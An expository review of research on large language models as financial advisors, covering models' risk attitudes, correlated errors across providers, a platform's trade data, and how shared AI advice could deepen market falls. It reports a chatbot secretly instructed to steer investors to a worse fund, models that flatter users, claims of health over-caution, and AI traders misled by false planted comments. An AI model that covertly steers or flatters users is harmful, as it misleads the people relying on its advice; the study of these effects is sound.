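A model that recommends holding few shares may be timid, or it may simply expect a crash. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated the two by recording perceived risk and the decision independently. They gave three tasks to six models and 100 people:

- flying a drone past obstacles in an unpredictable wind
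- deciding how urgently a simulated emergency patient needs treatment
- dividing money among three assets of low, medium and high volatility after seeing their recent prices

In each task, the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed in one of five categories from most cautious to boldest. For each model, they then estimated how the decision depends on the rating, using an ordered logistic regression:

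logit P(Y ≤ k | x) = θₖ − βx

Here Y is the category of the decision, x is the danger rating divided by 100, and β is how sharply decisions respond to perceived danger. The fitted equation gives an average decision for each rating. The model's risk attitude is the mean of these averages over all ratings, a number between 1 and 5. If two models both rate a market at 70, the one that puts more into the volatile asset has the bolder attitude. If one holds less because it rates the same market at 90, the models differ in belief.

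Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks, from most cautious to boldest: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The shared order is unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the fact that Grok 4 was set aside after the results were seen. Five models would fall into the same order in all three tasks by chance only once in 14,400 attempts, and the freedom to leave out any one of the six raises that to at most one in 2,400.

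The meaning of this order is less certain. The method assumes that a rating of 70 means the same thing for every model. A model that habitually gives high ratings will look bold, because it behaves at 80 the way others behave at 60. In the drone task, participants rated the danger after the flight, so a bad flight could have raised the rating. Grok 4 changed places in the order in this task. The models were also making the decisions themselves, and a model may be more or less careful when it advises somebody else.

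Sun and colleagues also report that the models' attitudes to risk fall in a narrow band, while people's attitudes run from very cautious to very bold. They show this in a chart but don't measure either spread. Comparing the ranges would be misleading because six draws from a normal distribution typically span only about half the range of a hundred draws from it. The finding is plausible, but confirming it would require more models or a comparison of standard deviations.

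For people who share one advisor, variation within a model matters more than variation between models. Among trials with similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 88% and Grok 4 80%. If a thousand investors described the same market to one of the more consistent models and said nothing about themselves, they would therefore get advice with nearly the same appetite for risk. An investor who switched to another provider could get advice with a noticeably different appetite.

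### Where the caution comes from

Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions and behave well. Sun and colleagues suspect that this second stage averages out human differences in attitude, but they didn't compare models before and after it.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, compared a much older model, Mistral 7B, before and after further training. They first asked 30 models whether they were risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and how much of $10 they would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The answers tended to be cautious, though some models were risk-neutral or risk-loving. They then trained copies of Mistral 7B to be harmless, helpful or honest, and one copy to be all three. The original had mostly described itself as risk-neutral. The copy trained to be all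 three answered "risk-averse" 98% of the time, and instructions to love risk did not easily undo the change.

That copy was also worse at scoring companies' investment plans from transcripts of earnings calls. Its average score was 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the original, and its scores no longer predicted what the companies went on to invest. Copies trained in only one of the three qualities predicted investment better than the original did. These results are evidence against heavy training of this kind, but are consistent with light training being useful.

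Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, so it is far smaller than the models people now consult. The $10 question is also a poor measure of how strong risk aversion is, because the bet has no expected gain and even someone slightly averse to risk should invest nothing. Sun and colleagues' six models are much closer to current products, although they all date from 2025. All six went through training of this general kind but ended up with different attitudes to risk.

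Comparisons of other small models suggest that the second stage of training does more to make a model's risk appetite adjustable than to lower it. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to measure clients' risk tolerance, worded neutrally, aggressively or cautiously. The table shows scores for two of the models before and after instruction training. Higher scores mean more tolerance of risk.

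| Model | Cautious wording | Neutral wording | Aggressive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

With neutral wording, the training lowered the scores by two to four points, and all six models stayed in the questionnaire's "average" band. But the training nearly tripled the effect of wording on Llama and raised it by two fifths on Qwen. It also made the choices more orderly. Wang, Li and Chen fitted standard utility functions to choices between lotteries, and the best one predicted 94% of the trained Llama's choices, compared with 70% of the untrained one's. If no utility function fits a model's choices well, the model doesn't really have a risk appetite to pass on.

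Caution can also be specific to a subject. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots are too cautious about health, partly because developers worry about liability, and that this harms anxious people. The paper's test, with three models and 21 questions, is too small to establish this, and some of its results suggest the opposite. Two people rated a sample of ten answers, and at least one judged that nine acknowledged the risk was low. Only one answer recommended an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

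### Shared mistakes

Models from different providers vary less in their beliefs about the odds than the number of providers suggests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by between 7 and 14 percentage points. If the same bias applied to the battery venture, a founder who asked whether it would succeed might hear 17% instead of 10%, and the expected payoff would look like 3.4 instead of 2. Biased beliefs can thus push clients towards a long shot even if the advisor is cautious about risk.

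Both of Spiro's figures could arise without the models sharing any misconceptions. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so two forecasters who know nothing and always say 40% have perfectly correlated errors. Roughly 70% of questions on Metaculus, where Spiro's events come from, turn out "no", so a forecaster who hedges towards 50% will overestimate "yes" on average. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares six models and reports a correlation between their squared errors of 0.42 on about 1,100 events from before their training ended and 0.62 on a similar number from after it. Hedging would also explain this increase. Models seem to be more alike about events that none of them has seen, and advice on a new venture usually concerns such events.

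Multiple-choice tests give a cleaner measure, because two models that simply don't know the answer should often choose different wrong ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had guessed at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The fifteen models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) agreed even more closely. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote of all fifteen on only 84.3%. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would mislead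 people too.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. On the 71-model test, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5 points. A client who always picks one of the best models will therefore tend to get one that makes similar errors to the other leading models, whoever developed it.

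Two further studies compare models from the same provider with models from different providers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a broad mix of questions and on a harder set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors models make when judging which of two answers is better.

| Task | Error correlation, same provider | Error correlation, different providers |
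|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Judging answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 (Gemini) | 0.42 |
| Forecasting events after training (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*) | 0.75 (Claude), 0.56 (Qwen) | 0.53 |

Switching providers clearly lowers the correlation only in forecasting, where it still stays above 0.5. These figures are close to the 0.48 that Kohli assumed for the agreement between models from different providers. Kohli's result barely depends on this value because one provider has so much of the market. The effective number of independent decision makers is 2.1 with a value of 0.4 and 1.9 with a value of 0.6.

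Other counts of independent models are similarly low. Five models that classified software packages in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones.

Averages over pairs can also hide how often every model fails at once, and so can the effective number, because it too depends only on pairs. Chen gave a set of mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. The excess over that prediction is based on only 17 problems, however, and a few faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern.

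Some models are less alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models and weaker open ones correlated at only 0.07, so a client could get a nearly independent second opinion by accepting a less accurate one. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, correlated at just 0.12, while those of the weaker models correlated at 0.90. That contradicts the finding that better models are more alike, but the test had only 62 questions, so the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36.

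### Shared ideas

All of these tests have a right answer, but a founder who asks what kind of company to start has no list of options to choose from. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known attempt to measure sameness in open-ended answers. In its main example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time. The answers reportedly formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

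Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and disputed the description. In their 750 answers, the river appeared in 80.5%, the weaver in 13.6%, and dozens of other comparisons less often. Much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among answers that gave only one, 85% used the river. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

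Schaeffer and colleagues also make a more general criticism of how similarity is measured. *Artificial Hivemind* counts two answers as alike if their numerical similarity score exceeds 0.8, and compares answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the same request passed that threshold 20% to 32% of the time even when they expressed different ideas. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither team collected answers from people, who may well give similar answers too.

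The dispute is mostly about the rarer answers, and both sides find that one answer is much more common than the others. That alone is a concern if clients act on the first suggestion they get. The rarer answers matter if clients ask for several suggestions or word their requests differently, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

### Flattery as a source of variety

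Developers also train models to please users, which may keep users' decisions from becoming more alike. Guo and colleagues distinguish too much harmlessness, which makes models overly cautious, from too much helpfulness, which makes them flatter users. Bold and timid users get the same careful answer from a cautious model, but flattery reinforces each user's instincts, so their decisions stay as different as they were before.

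The questionnaire scores show that models can behave this way. Changing the wording from cautious to aggressive moved the trained Llama's score by 27 points, about five times the gap of roughly 5 points among the six models when the wording was neutral. In Kohli's formula, this would mean a high h (the share of the variation in advice that comes from the client's own circumstances) and an effective number closer to 12 than to 2. But Wang, Li and Chen set the tone deliberately, in small models that were answering for themselves. Real clients may give fainter hints, and those who give none would all get the default advice. Some models, such as the heavily trained Mistral, barely adjust even when told to.

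Flattering users about their appetite for risk also leaves their shared beliefs unchanged. If an advisor wrongly makes the battery venture look like a losing bet, a risk-neutral founder will turn it down along with the most timid. In that case, founders' choices will vary only if the advisor also slants the facts to suit each user. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that some AI search tools do this, finding different sources for a user who asks why a medical procedure is safe and one who asks why it is dangerous. Such a tool keeps a group's choices varied, but its advice is much less useful because it preserves people's errors as well as their insights.

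A flattering advisor also would not keep people's decisions different when their moods change together. In a market scare, it would tell nearly all its frightened clients that they are right to sell.

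## How asking AI changes the risks people take

If AI advisors mostly flatter their clients, people who start using one should keep investing much as they did before. Trading records can show whether they do. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, began with three possibilities: an AI advisor might move people towards diversified funds, encourage them to pick more shares by making research easier, or affirm what they already believed and change nothing.

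### What investors bought after asking

The data come from Mezzi, a wealth-management platform for private investors in the US, which introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger matched customers' questions and the assistant's answers with the trades that followed. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, reports 70,000 question-and-answer pairs. The trade data cover every account a customer had linked to the platform, including accounts at other companies. Gupta supervised the research, and Baldinger was an unpaid contractor for Mezzi with no financial interest in the company.

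Customers began using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. This method takes the change in people's purchases after they adopt the assistant and subtracts the change over the same months among people who have not yet adopted it. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affects everybody, such as a rising market. After adoption, index funds, which hold all or most of the shares in a market index, gained 7.6 percentage points relative to individual shares. Gupta puts this gain at about 23% of the earlier level, so index funds must have made up roughly a third of purchases before. The shift appeared in the month of adoption, with no such trend among adopters beforehand, and was still there nine months later.

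Most of the talk about funds came from the assistant. Customers asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended one in 18% of its answers. When a customer mentioned no particular share, about 90% of its buy recommendations were for funds. Within ten trading days, customers acted on 36% of the answers that contained a buy recommendation. Some of them would have made the same purchase anyway, so the 7.6 points are better evidence of influence than the 36%.

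Baldinger measures the benefit as a fall in "return loss", the expected return that an investor gives up by being poorly diversified at a given level of risk. Suppose the market is expected to return 6% a year more than cash, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 16%. An investor's portfolio has a beta of 1, which means that it tends to move one for one with the market, plus idiosyncratic volatility of 12%. Its total volatility is √(16² + 12²) = 20%. A market fund scaled up with borrowed money to the same 20% would have an expected return of 6 × 20/16 = 7.5% above cash. The investor expects only 6%, so the return loss is 1.5 points a year. In general,

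return loss = μ(σ/σₘ − β)

where μ is the market's expected return above cash, σ and σₘ are the volatilities of the portfolio and the market, and β is the portfolio's beta.

Gupta reports that the idiosyncratic volatility of the investments customers bought fell by 11% to 14%. If the whole portfolio's idiosyncratic volatility in the example fell by an eighth, from 12% to 10.5%, the return loss would drop from 1.5 points to about 1.2. For the real portfolios, Baldinger estimates a drop in return loss of 0.43 points on average, and 1.01 points for the less diversified ones. These are gains in expected return, not realized profits.

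### One edit to the instructions

People may start using an AI assistant just when they are already losing interest in picking shares, so the change could be wrongly attributed to the assistant. Mezzi accidentally tested this in December 2025, when it rewrote the standing instructions that the model receives before every question to encourage recommendations of specific tickers (the short codes that identify shares and funds). It reversed the change in January 2026. Gupta reports that the proportion of answers explicitly recommending buying a ticker rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. Funds as a proportion of purchases rose by 8 percentage points while the new instructions were in force and fell by 8 percentage points afterwards.

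Customers had no say in the change, so their own preferences can't easily explain the rise and fall in purchases. The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. December and January are unusual months for investors because of tax deadlines and new retirement contributions, so part of the rise and fall could be seasonal. Purchases also didn't change in proportion to the advice. Recommendations fell almost twice as far in January as they had risen in December, but purchases rose and fell by the same 8 points.

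Even so, this is the clearest case so far of a common cause affecting many people's decisions through advice. A company edited a single text, and within weeks its customers' purchases shifted in the same direction.

The shift can be much larger in an experiment. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes one by Joshua Greubel, Henrik Guhling and Fabian Herweg of the University of Bayreuth, in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any given contribution, one fund paid more whatever the index did, so the right choice didn't depend on taste for risk. Without advice, 64% chose correctly. Others talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen by coin toss. When it promoted the better fund, 87% chose correctly, and when it promoted the worse one, 34% did. Telling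 people that a bank stood to gain from their choice made no difference. Human advisers paid to promote the worse fund misled fewer people, and 49% of their clients still chose the better one.

In that experiment, each investor's chatbot had its own coin toss. If a single toss had decided the instructions for everyone, the average investor would have been right 60.5% of the time, only slightly less often than without advice. But depending on the toss, either all investors would have had an 87% chance of being right or all would have had a 34% chance. The correlation between any two investors' results would have been about 0.29. For a large population of such investors, the formula for the effective number of independent decision makers gives about 3.4.

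Mezzi's customers moved far less than that, which is not surprising because they had their own money at stake and established habits, and the new instructions encouraged specific advice instead of covertly promoting one product.

### The same fund for different reasons

Gupta attributes the assistant's influence to personalization. Customers were more likely to follow answers that discussed their own holdings, which the platform passes to the model. Including other information about the customer or their preferences had no detectable effect.

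On Mezzi, personalizing the advice mostly changed the reasons given, while the conclusion stayed much the same. Gupta reports that a single fund, Vanguard's VTI, received 54% of the AI's recommendations, although it holds 16% of the assets in its category. (The comparison suggests that the 54% may also refer to that category and not to all recommendations.) An investor with too much in oil companies and one with too much in banks can each get an argument for VTI based on their own portfolio. The amount of personal detail in an answer is therefore a poor guide to h, the personal share in Kohli's formula.

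Investors' holdings can become more similar without adding risk for the group. VTI holds nearly every listed US company, so a customer who swaps a few shares for it removes idiosyncratic risk but keeps market risk. The table continues the earlier example, assuming market volatility of 16%, a beta of 1 for everyone, and idiosyncratic risks that are independent across investors.

| Idiosyncratic volatility | Each investor's total volatility | Correlation between two investors | Volatility of a large group's average |
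|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20% | 0.64 | 16% |
| 10.5% | 19.1% | 0.70 | 16% |
| 0 | 16% | 1 | 16% |

When all the investors move to VTI, the correlation rises to 1 and the effective number of investors falls to 1, but the group's average return is exactly as volatile as before. Common risk, r s², stays the same because r rises only as a result of s falling. The effective number is therefore a misleading measure of harm when advice removes people's private risks. If many investors had started with the same few popular shares, the risks specific to those shares would already have been partly shared, and moving everyone to VTI would make the group safer.

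The 54% also overstates how much sameness the assistant creates. Some customers would otherwise have bought another broad US fund with almost the same returns as VTI, so choosing VTI instead hardly changes their risk. This analysis assumes that the market's volatility stays the same, but it could change if enough people trade the same fund at the same time.

### A different question, a riskier answer

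Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, found nearly the opposite advice. From August 2025 they collected daily recommendations from versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose shares had recently risen and were expensive relative to their book value. ChatGPT 5.0's portfolios held about 20 assets, with 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia. Gemini's median portfolio had 4.5 stocks. Across the models, the portfolios averaged 40.9% in semiconductor companies and had an average beta of 1.6.

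Press coverage strongly influenced these choices. The average company in the portfolios had about 156,800 news articles, compared with 16,500 for companies in general. The portfolios beat the S&P 500 index of large US companies by 1.7 points over six months, but Carlin and colleagues found no significant advantage over companies of similar size, valuation and recent performance.

If people followed this advice, their common risk would rise. A portfolio with a beta of 1.6 falls by about 16% when the market falls by 10%. Followers would also share Nvidia's idiosyncratic risk, and anyone with a fifth of their money in the company would lose a tenth of their money if the share price halved. Switching providers would offer limited protection, since all the models tended to recommend big, successful technology companies.

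The likeliest reason for the conflict with Baldinger's results is the question. Carlin and colleagues asked for a portfolio of stocks to beat a market index over a year, or for active management of an existing portfolio. An index fund can't beat its own index, so a model that recommended one would have failed the task. They did find in advance that the tone and exact language of a request made no difference, but every version asked for much the same thing. Mezzi's customers asked whatever they liked, and when they named no share, the assistant nearly always chose a fund. (The studies also differ in what the model could see, because Mezzi's assistant knew the customer's holdings.)

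*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check because ordinary people wrote the questions. The researchers asked a sample of 1,000 adults for prompts about spending and investing, sent these to recent GPT and Gemini models, and simulated the outcomes of following the answers from age 22 to 89. The advice favoured diversified stock funds, with less money in stocks after age 45. This resembles what Baldinger saw, even though these models had no access to a linked portfolio.

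The age of the models also matters. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann gave a neutral request for investment products to ChatGPT 3.5 and the versions of Copilot and Gemini available at the time. The resulting portfolios leaned too heavily towards the US, particular industries, recent trends, active management and high fees. But the study compared them with a fund that holds shares from around the world, and a portfolio can be worse than that fund and still be much better than what the investor held before.

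ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that Carlin and colleagues believe their requests resemble those of retail investors. That is surely true for some investors, who will ask how to beat the market, but others will ask where to put $50 a month. A shared advisor could then lead the careful investors into the same index fund and the ambitious ones into the same twenty shares. The second group deserves more concern, even if it is much smaller.

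### How far advice follows the client

Clients who state different risk appetites generally get different advice. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 imaginary investors, who differed in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and experience. The models generally considered these characteristics when setting a portfolio's risk. Larger models responded to them more than smaller ones, and general-purpose models more than fine-tuned ones, which developers have trained further for a narrower use. The portfolios' past performance was about as good as that of professionally managed ones.

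Fieberg and colleagues also found signs of home bias, a preference for companies in the investor's own country. Home bias is usually a fault because it leaves people exposed to one economy. Its effect on correlation is mixed, since it makes investments more alike among clients in the same country but keeps them different between countries.

These imaginary investors all had a stated preference. When a client states none, the default risk profile depends on the provider. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that the default profiles of GPT, Gemini and Llama differed substantially.

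Small hints about the client also change the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues found that prompts written by men led to advice to hold more in stocks than prompts written by women. Two thirds of the difference came from the content of the prompts. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", and men words such as "crypto" and "growth". The remaining third came from the model changing its answer when the researchers labelled the same prompt as a woman's. Fieberg and colleagues, however, found no evidence of gender discrimination. Advising women to hold less in stocks could reflect reasonable guesses about their circumstances or a stereotype, but either way it makes people of the same sex more alike.

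Wording also affects AI assessments in professional use. EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* describes tests of nine OpenAI models by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. Framing had the strongest effects when the models assessed hypothetical drawdowns (falls from a previous peak) and whether clients would stay. In a market scare, this sensitivity to wording would have the same effect as flattery.

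### Executives and Nvidia's share price

Managers who consult AI may become bolder. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), in Harvard Business Review, describes an experiment in which about 300 managers and executives were shown Nvidia's recent share price and asked to predict it a month ahead. Half then discussed the share with peers, and the other half consulted ChatGPT. Afterwards everyone could revise their forecast.

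The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their originals. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. Using ChatGPT also made executives more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while talking to peers made them less likely to. One suggested cause, in a summary by the technology site Dataconomy, is that ChatGPT projected Nvidia's past rise into the future. That error would affect everyone who asked ChatGPT, while peers' mistakes vary from one company to the next.

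The accuracy result is weak because everyone was forecasting the same share, Nvidia, so optimism was right or wrong for all of them at once. A better month for Nvidia could have reversed the ranking. The changes in optimism and confidence are more convincing because they don't depend on what the share did next. The version of ChatGPT used is also at least a year and a half old, and AI forecasting has improved a great deal since.

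The executives gave forecasts and did not invest, so the experiment concerns beliefs and confidence, not risk appetite. Both can still change the size of a bet. In the standard mean-variance model, an investor puts into a risky asset the share

expected return above cash / (risk aversion × variance)

Suppose a manager has a risk aversion of 2.5 and expects a return of 5% above cash with a standard deviation of 20%. They invest 0.05 / (2.5 × 0.04) = 50% of their money. If a conversation with ChatGPT raises their expected return to 6% and lowers their estimate of the standard deviation to 18%, they invest 74%. Their risk aversion hasn't changed, but an observer who saw only the larger investment would think it had fallen.

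### Bolder, more cautious or more alike

Whether AI advice leads people to take more or less risk seems to depend on how much they already take. Mezzi's less diversified customers reduced their return loss the most. Choukhmane and colleagues compared the simulated advice with what their respondents were already doing, and found that it would bring more people into the stock market and lower the share of stocks at older ages. Someone with all their savings in cash would take more risk by following it, while a 60-year-old with everything in stocks would take less. If everybody moved halfway from their present share of stocks to a recommended 60%, the spread would halve, though the average might barely change.

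Convergence is therefore the best-supported effect for ordinary savings. The evidence that AI leads people to take more risk comes from narrower settings, where they asked about one fashionable share or requested a portfolio to beat the market. Little evidence suggests that AI makes investors more cautious overall, although some models give cautious answers by default. Baldinger's customers changed which risks they took, and moving from single shares to funds can leave the total amount invested in shares unchanged.

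Other trading data are loosely consistent with this picture. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research co-authored by Xiumin Martin of Washington University in St. Louis, which found that private investors' trades around earnings calls have become more like institutions' trades since ChatGPT's release. David Hirshleifer and colleagues link AI content on one investment platform to less disagreement among users and better-informed trading. They also find that on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for speculative bets, AI use tends to rise after a surge of buying and is associated with the spread of sentiment. Enthusiasm on that forum seems to come before the AI use, which may then help spread it.

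The simulated advice was weaker when circumstances changed. It let portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them by selling some of what had risen and buying what had fallen. Vereckey reports that it also told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings to draw on. For one unemployed person that is a modest error on the side of caution, but in a recession many people ask the same question in the same month and could receive the same advice.

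## How a shared advisor can calm or deepen a market fall

When many people receive the same advice at once, advice to sell does damage fastest, because each sale lowers the price for everyone who still owns the asset. Investors had this problem before AI, once because they shared a rule for selling and once because they held similar positions.

### October 1987 and August 2007

In the 1980s, many large US investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. In a simple version, an investor chooses a floor for their wealth and holds shares worth a fixed multiple of the amount above it. Suppose an investor has 100, a floor of 80 and a multiple of 3, so they hold 3 × 20 = 60 in shares. If the market falls by 10%, the shares are worth 54 and the investor has 94 in total, 14 above the floor. They can now hold only 3 × 14 = 42 in shares, so they have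 to sell 12.

One small investor can do this without affecting anyone else. But in October 1987, according to estimates that Kohli cites, investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by such formulas, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. On 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by 22.6%. Economists still disagree about how much of that fall portfolio insurance caused, but the mechanism is simple:

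1. Prices fall for some outside reason.
2. The fall triggers the same rule for many investors.
3. They all sell at once, and buyers will take that many shares only at a lower price.
4. The lower price triggers the rule again.

If every 1% fall triggers enough selling to lower prices by a further κ%, an initial fall of d grows to

d(1 + κ + κ² + …) = d / (1 − κ)

A 4% fall becomes 8% if κ is 0.5 and 20% if κ is 0.8. If κ reaches 1, the formula gives no limit to the fall, and something else has to stop it. In Kohli's version, κ rises with the share of the market that follows the rule, how sharply the rule cuts holdings, and how far each sale moves the price.

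In August 2007, a number of hedge funds lost money because they held similar positions. They had picked shares with similar statistical models, buying those they expected to do well and betting against others. When some funds reduced their positions, the shares they had bought fell and those they had bet against rose. Other funds with the same positions lost money and reduced theirs too. Most of the losses fell on these funds, and the market as a whole moved much less.

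An AI advisor could contribute to a fall like that of 1987 by telling all its users to cut their risk after prices drop, or to losses like those of 2007 by steering them all towards the same shares.

### Better traders, more alike

More capable models may trade better individually and yet behave more alike, as Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, argue. They divide each trade into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder:

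trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

Here λ is how strongly the trader responds to a wrong price. Independent remainders cancel out across many traders, but correlated ones don't, for the same reason that common risk doesn't average out across firms.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the mispricing, the recent price trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. They averaged each model's answers over five attempts, removed its response to mispricing, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on tests of general ability had more similar remainders. Ability and a shared developer together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs, depending on the ability test, but sharing a developer had no detectable effect. The correlated part was about half of one model's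 variance, and Kohli's figure of 0.48 for agreement between models comes from this result.

The evidence for this trend is weaker than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs are not independent. Each model appears in six of them. The paper's list includes a model with only 3 billion parameters, and one erratic model of that kind would lower six correlations and could create much of the trend. The result about developers is weaker still, because the list has two models from each of four developers, so a test with seven of them includes only three pairs from the same developer. Still, the trend agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, from a much larger sample, that more accurate models share more of their errors.

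The remainders are also not all errors. If analysts' opinions contain real information, good traders should respond to them, and will do so in the same direction. This correlation is harmful only when the shared information is wrong.

Ross and colleagues tested both cases in a simulated market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two thirds. AI traders, all running the same model, replaced a growing share of noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Each AI trader saw an imperfect estimate of the true value. As their share grew, the price followed the true value more closely. With only AI traders, the average pricing error was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, had the largest error because it traded most cautiously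 when prices were wrong. However, any program that compared the price with the estimate could do better than random traders.

In a second set of runs, every trader also read eight comments on the market in each round. Mixed, generic comments did little harm. But when all eight claimed that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower one, the error grew with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were mixed, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when they were false.

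The false comments don't fully account for an error that large. A market with only noise traders should be wrong by at least 10 points on average, because they can't follow the jumps in value. (A price that stays at 100 is right for a third of the rounds, 20 points off for a third and 10 points off for the rest.) The error was five to seven times that, so it should have been at least 50 points. If the AI traders had simply accepted the comments, the price would have been about 26 to 31 points too low. They therefore seem to have kept selling below even the false value, as people do in a panic.

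These results come from only five runs per setting in the first set and three in the second. The test was also severe, because every comment agreed, the falsehood lasted for the whole simulation and no trader had another source of opinion. Clients of an AI advisor can read the news, but their situation is fairly similar to that of the simulated traders if they all ask about the same rumour and the advisor relies on the same few web pages.

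### Shared views or shared selling rules

Kohli, an independent researcher, disagrees with Ross and colleagues about the main cause of market-wide falls. In Kohli's simulation, clients' views are only about as varied as those of two independent investors, yet market-wide selling does not increase with fewer providers. When the software acted strongly on its views, it caused extreme five-day falls of 205 basis points with fully independent views and 144 with a single provider. Kohli also simulated 240 economies with randomly chosen settings and found that provider concentration did not predict later extreme selling.

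Shared views mostly move money between shares, but they also reduce the effect of general selling on prices. In Kohli's market, the price moves with the square root of the outstanding imbalance between buying and selling. If a share has no imbalance, selling one unit lowers the price by 1. If buying already exceeds selling by 4 units, selling one unit lowers the price by only √4 − √3 = 0.27. If selling exceeds buying by 4 units, it lowers the price by √5 − √4 = 0.24. Shared views leave many shares with large imbalances, so general selling moves their prices less. The benefit is small because those shares are already mispriced.

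The selling came mainly from automatic rules. Half of the clients had a volatility target, which cut their holdings when prices swung more than a set amount. With a target of 12%, for example, a rise in volatility from 12% to 24% halves the holding. Three in ten had a rule that halved their holdings after a loss of 15%. The software checked these rules every day and traded immediately. Clients were also more likely to consult it after large market moves, with a 10% chance after a quiet day and a 70% chance after a move of four standard deviations.

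Kohli compared this software with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The faster software caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling. Even at 15% of the market, the largest share assumed, it raised the index's yearly volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, so a regulator who watched ordinary volatility would hardly notice the effect.

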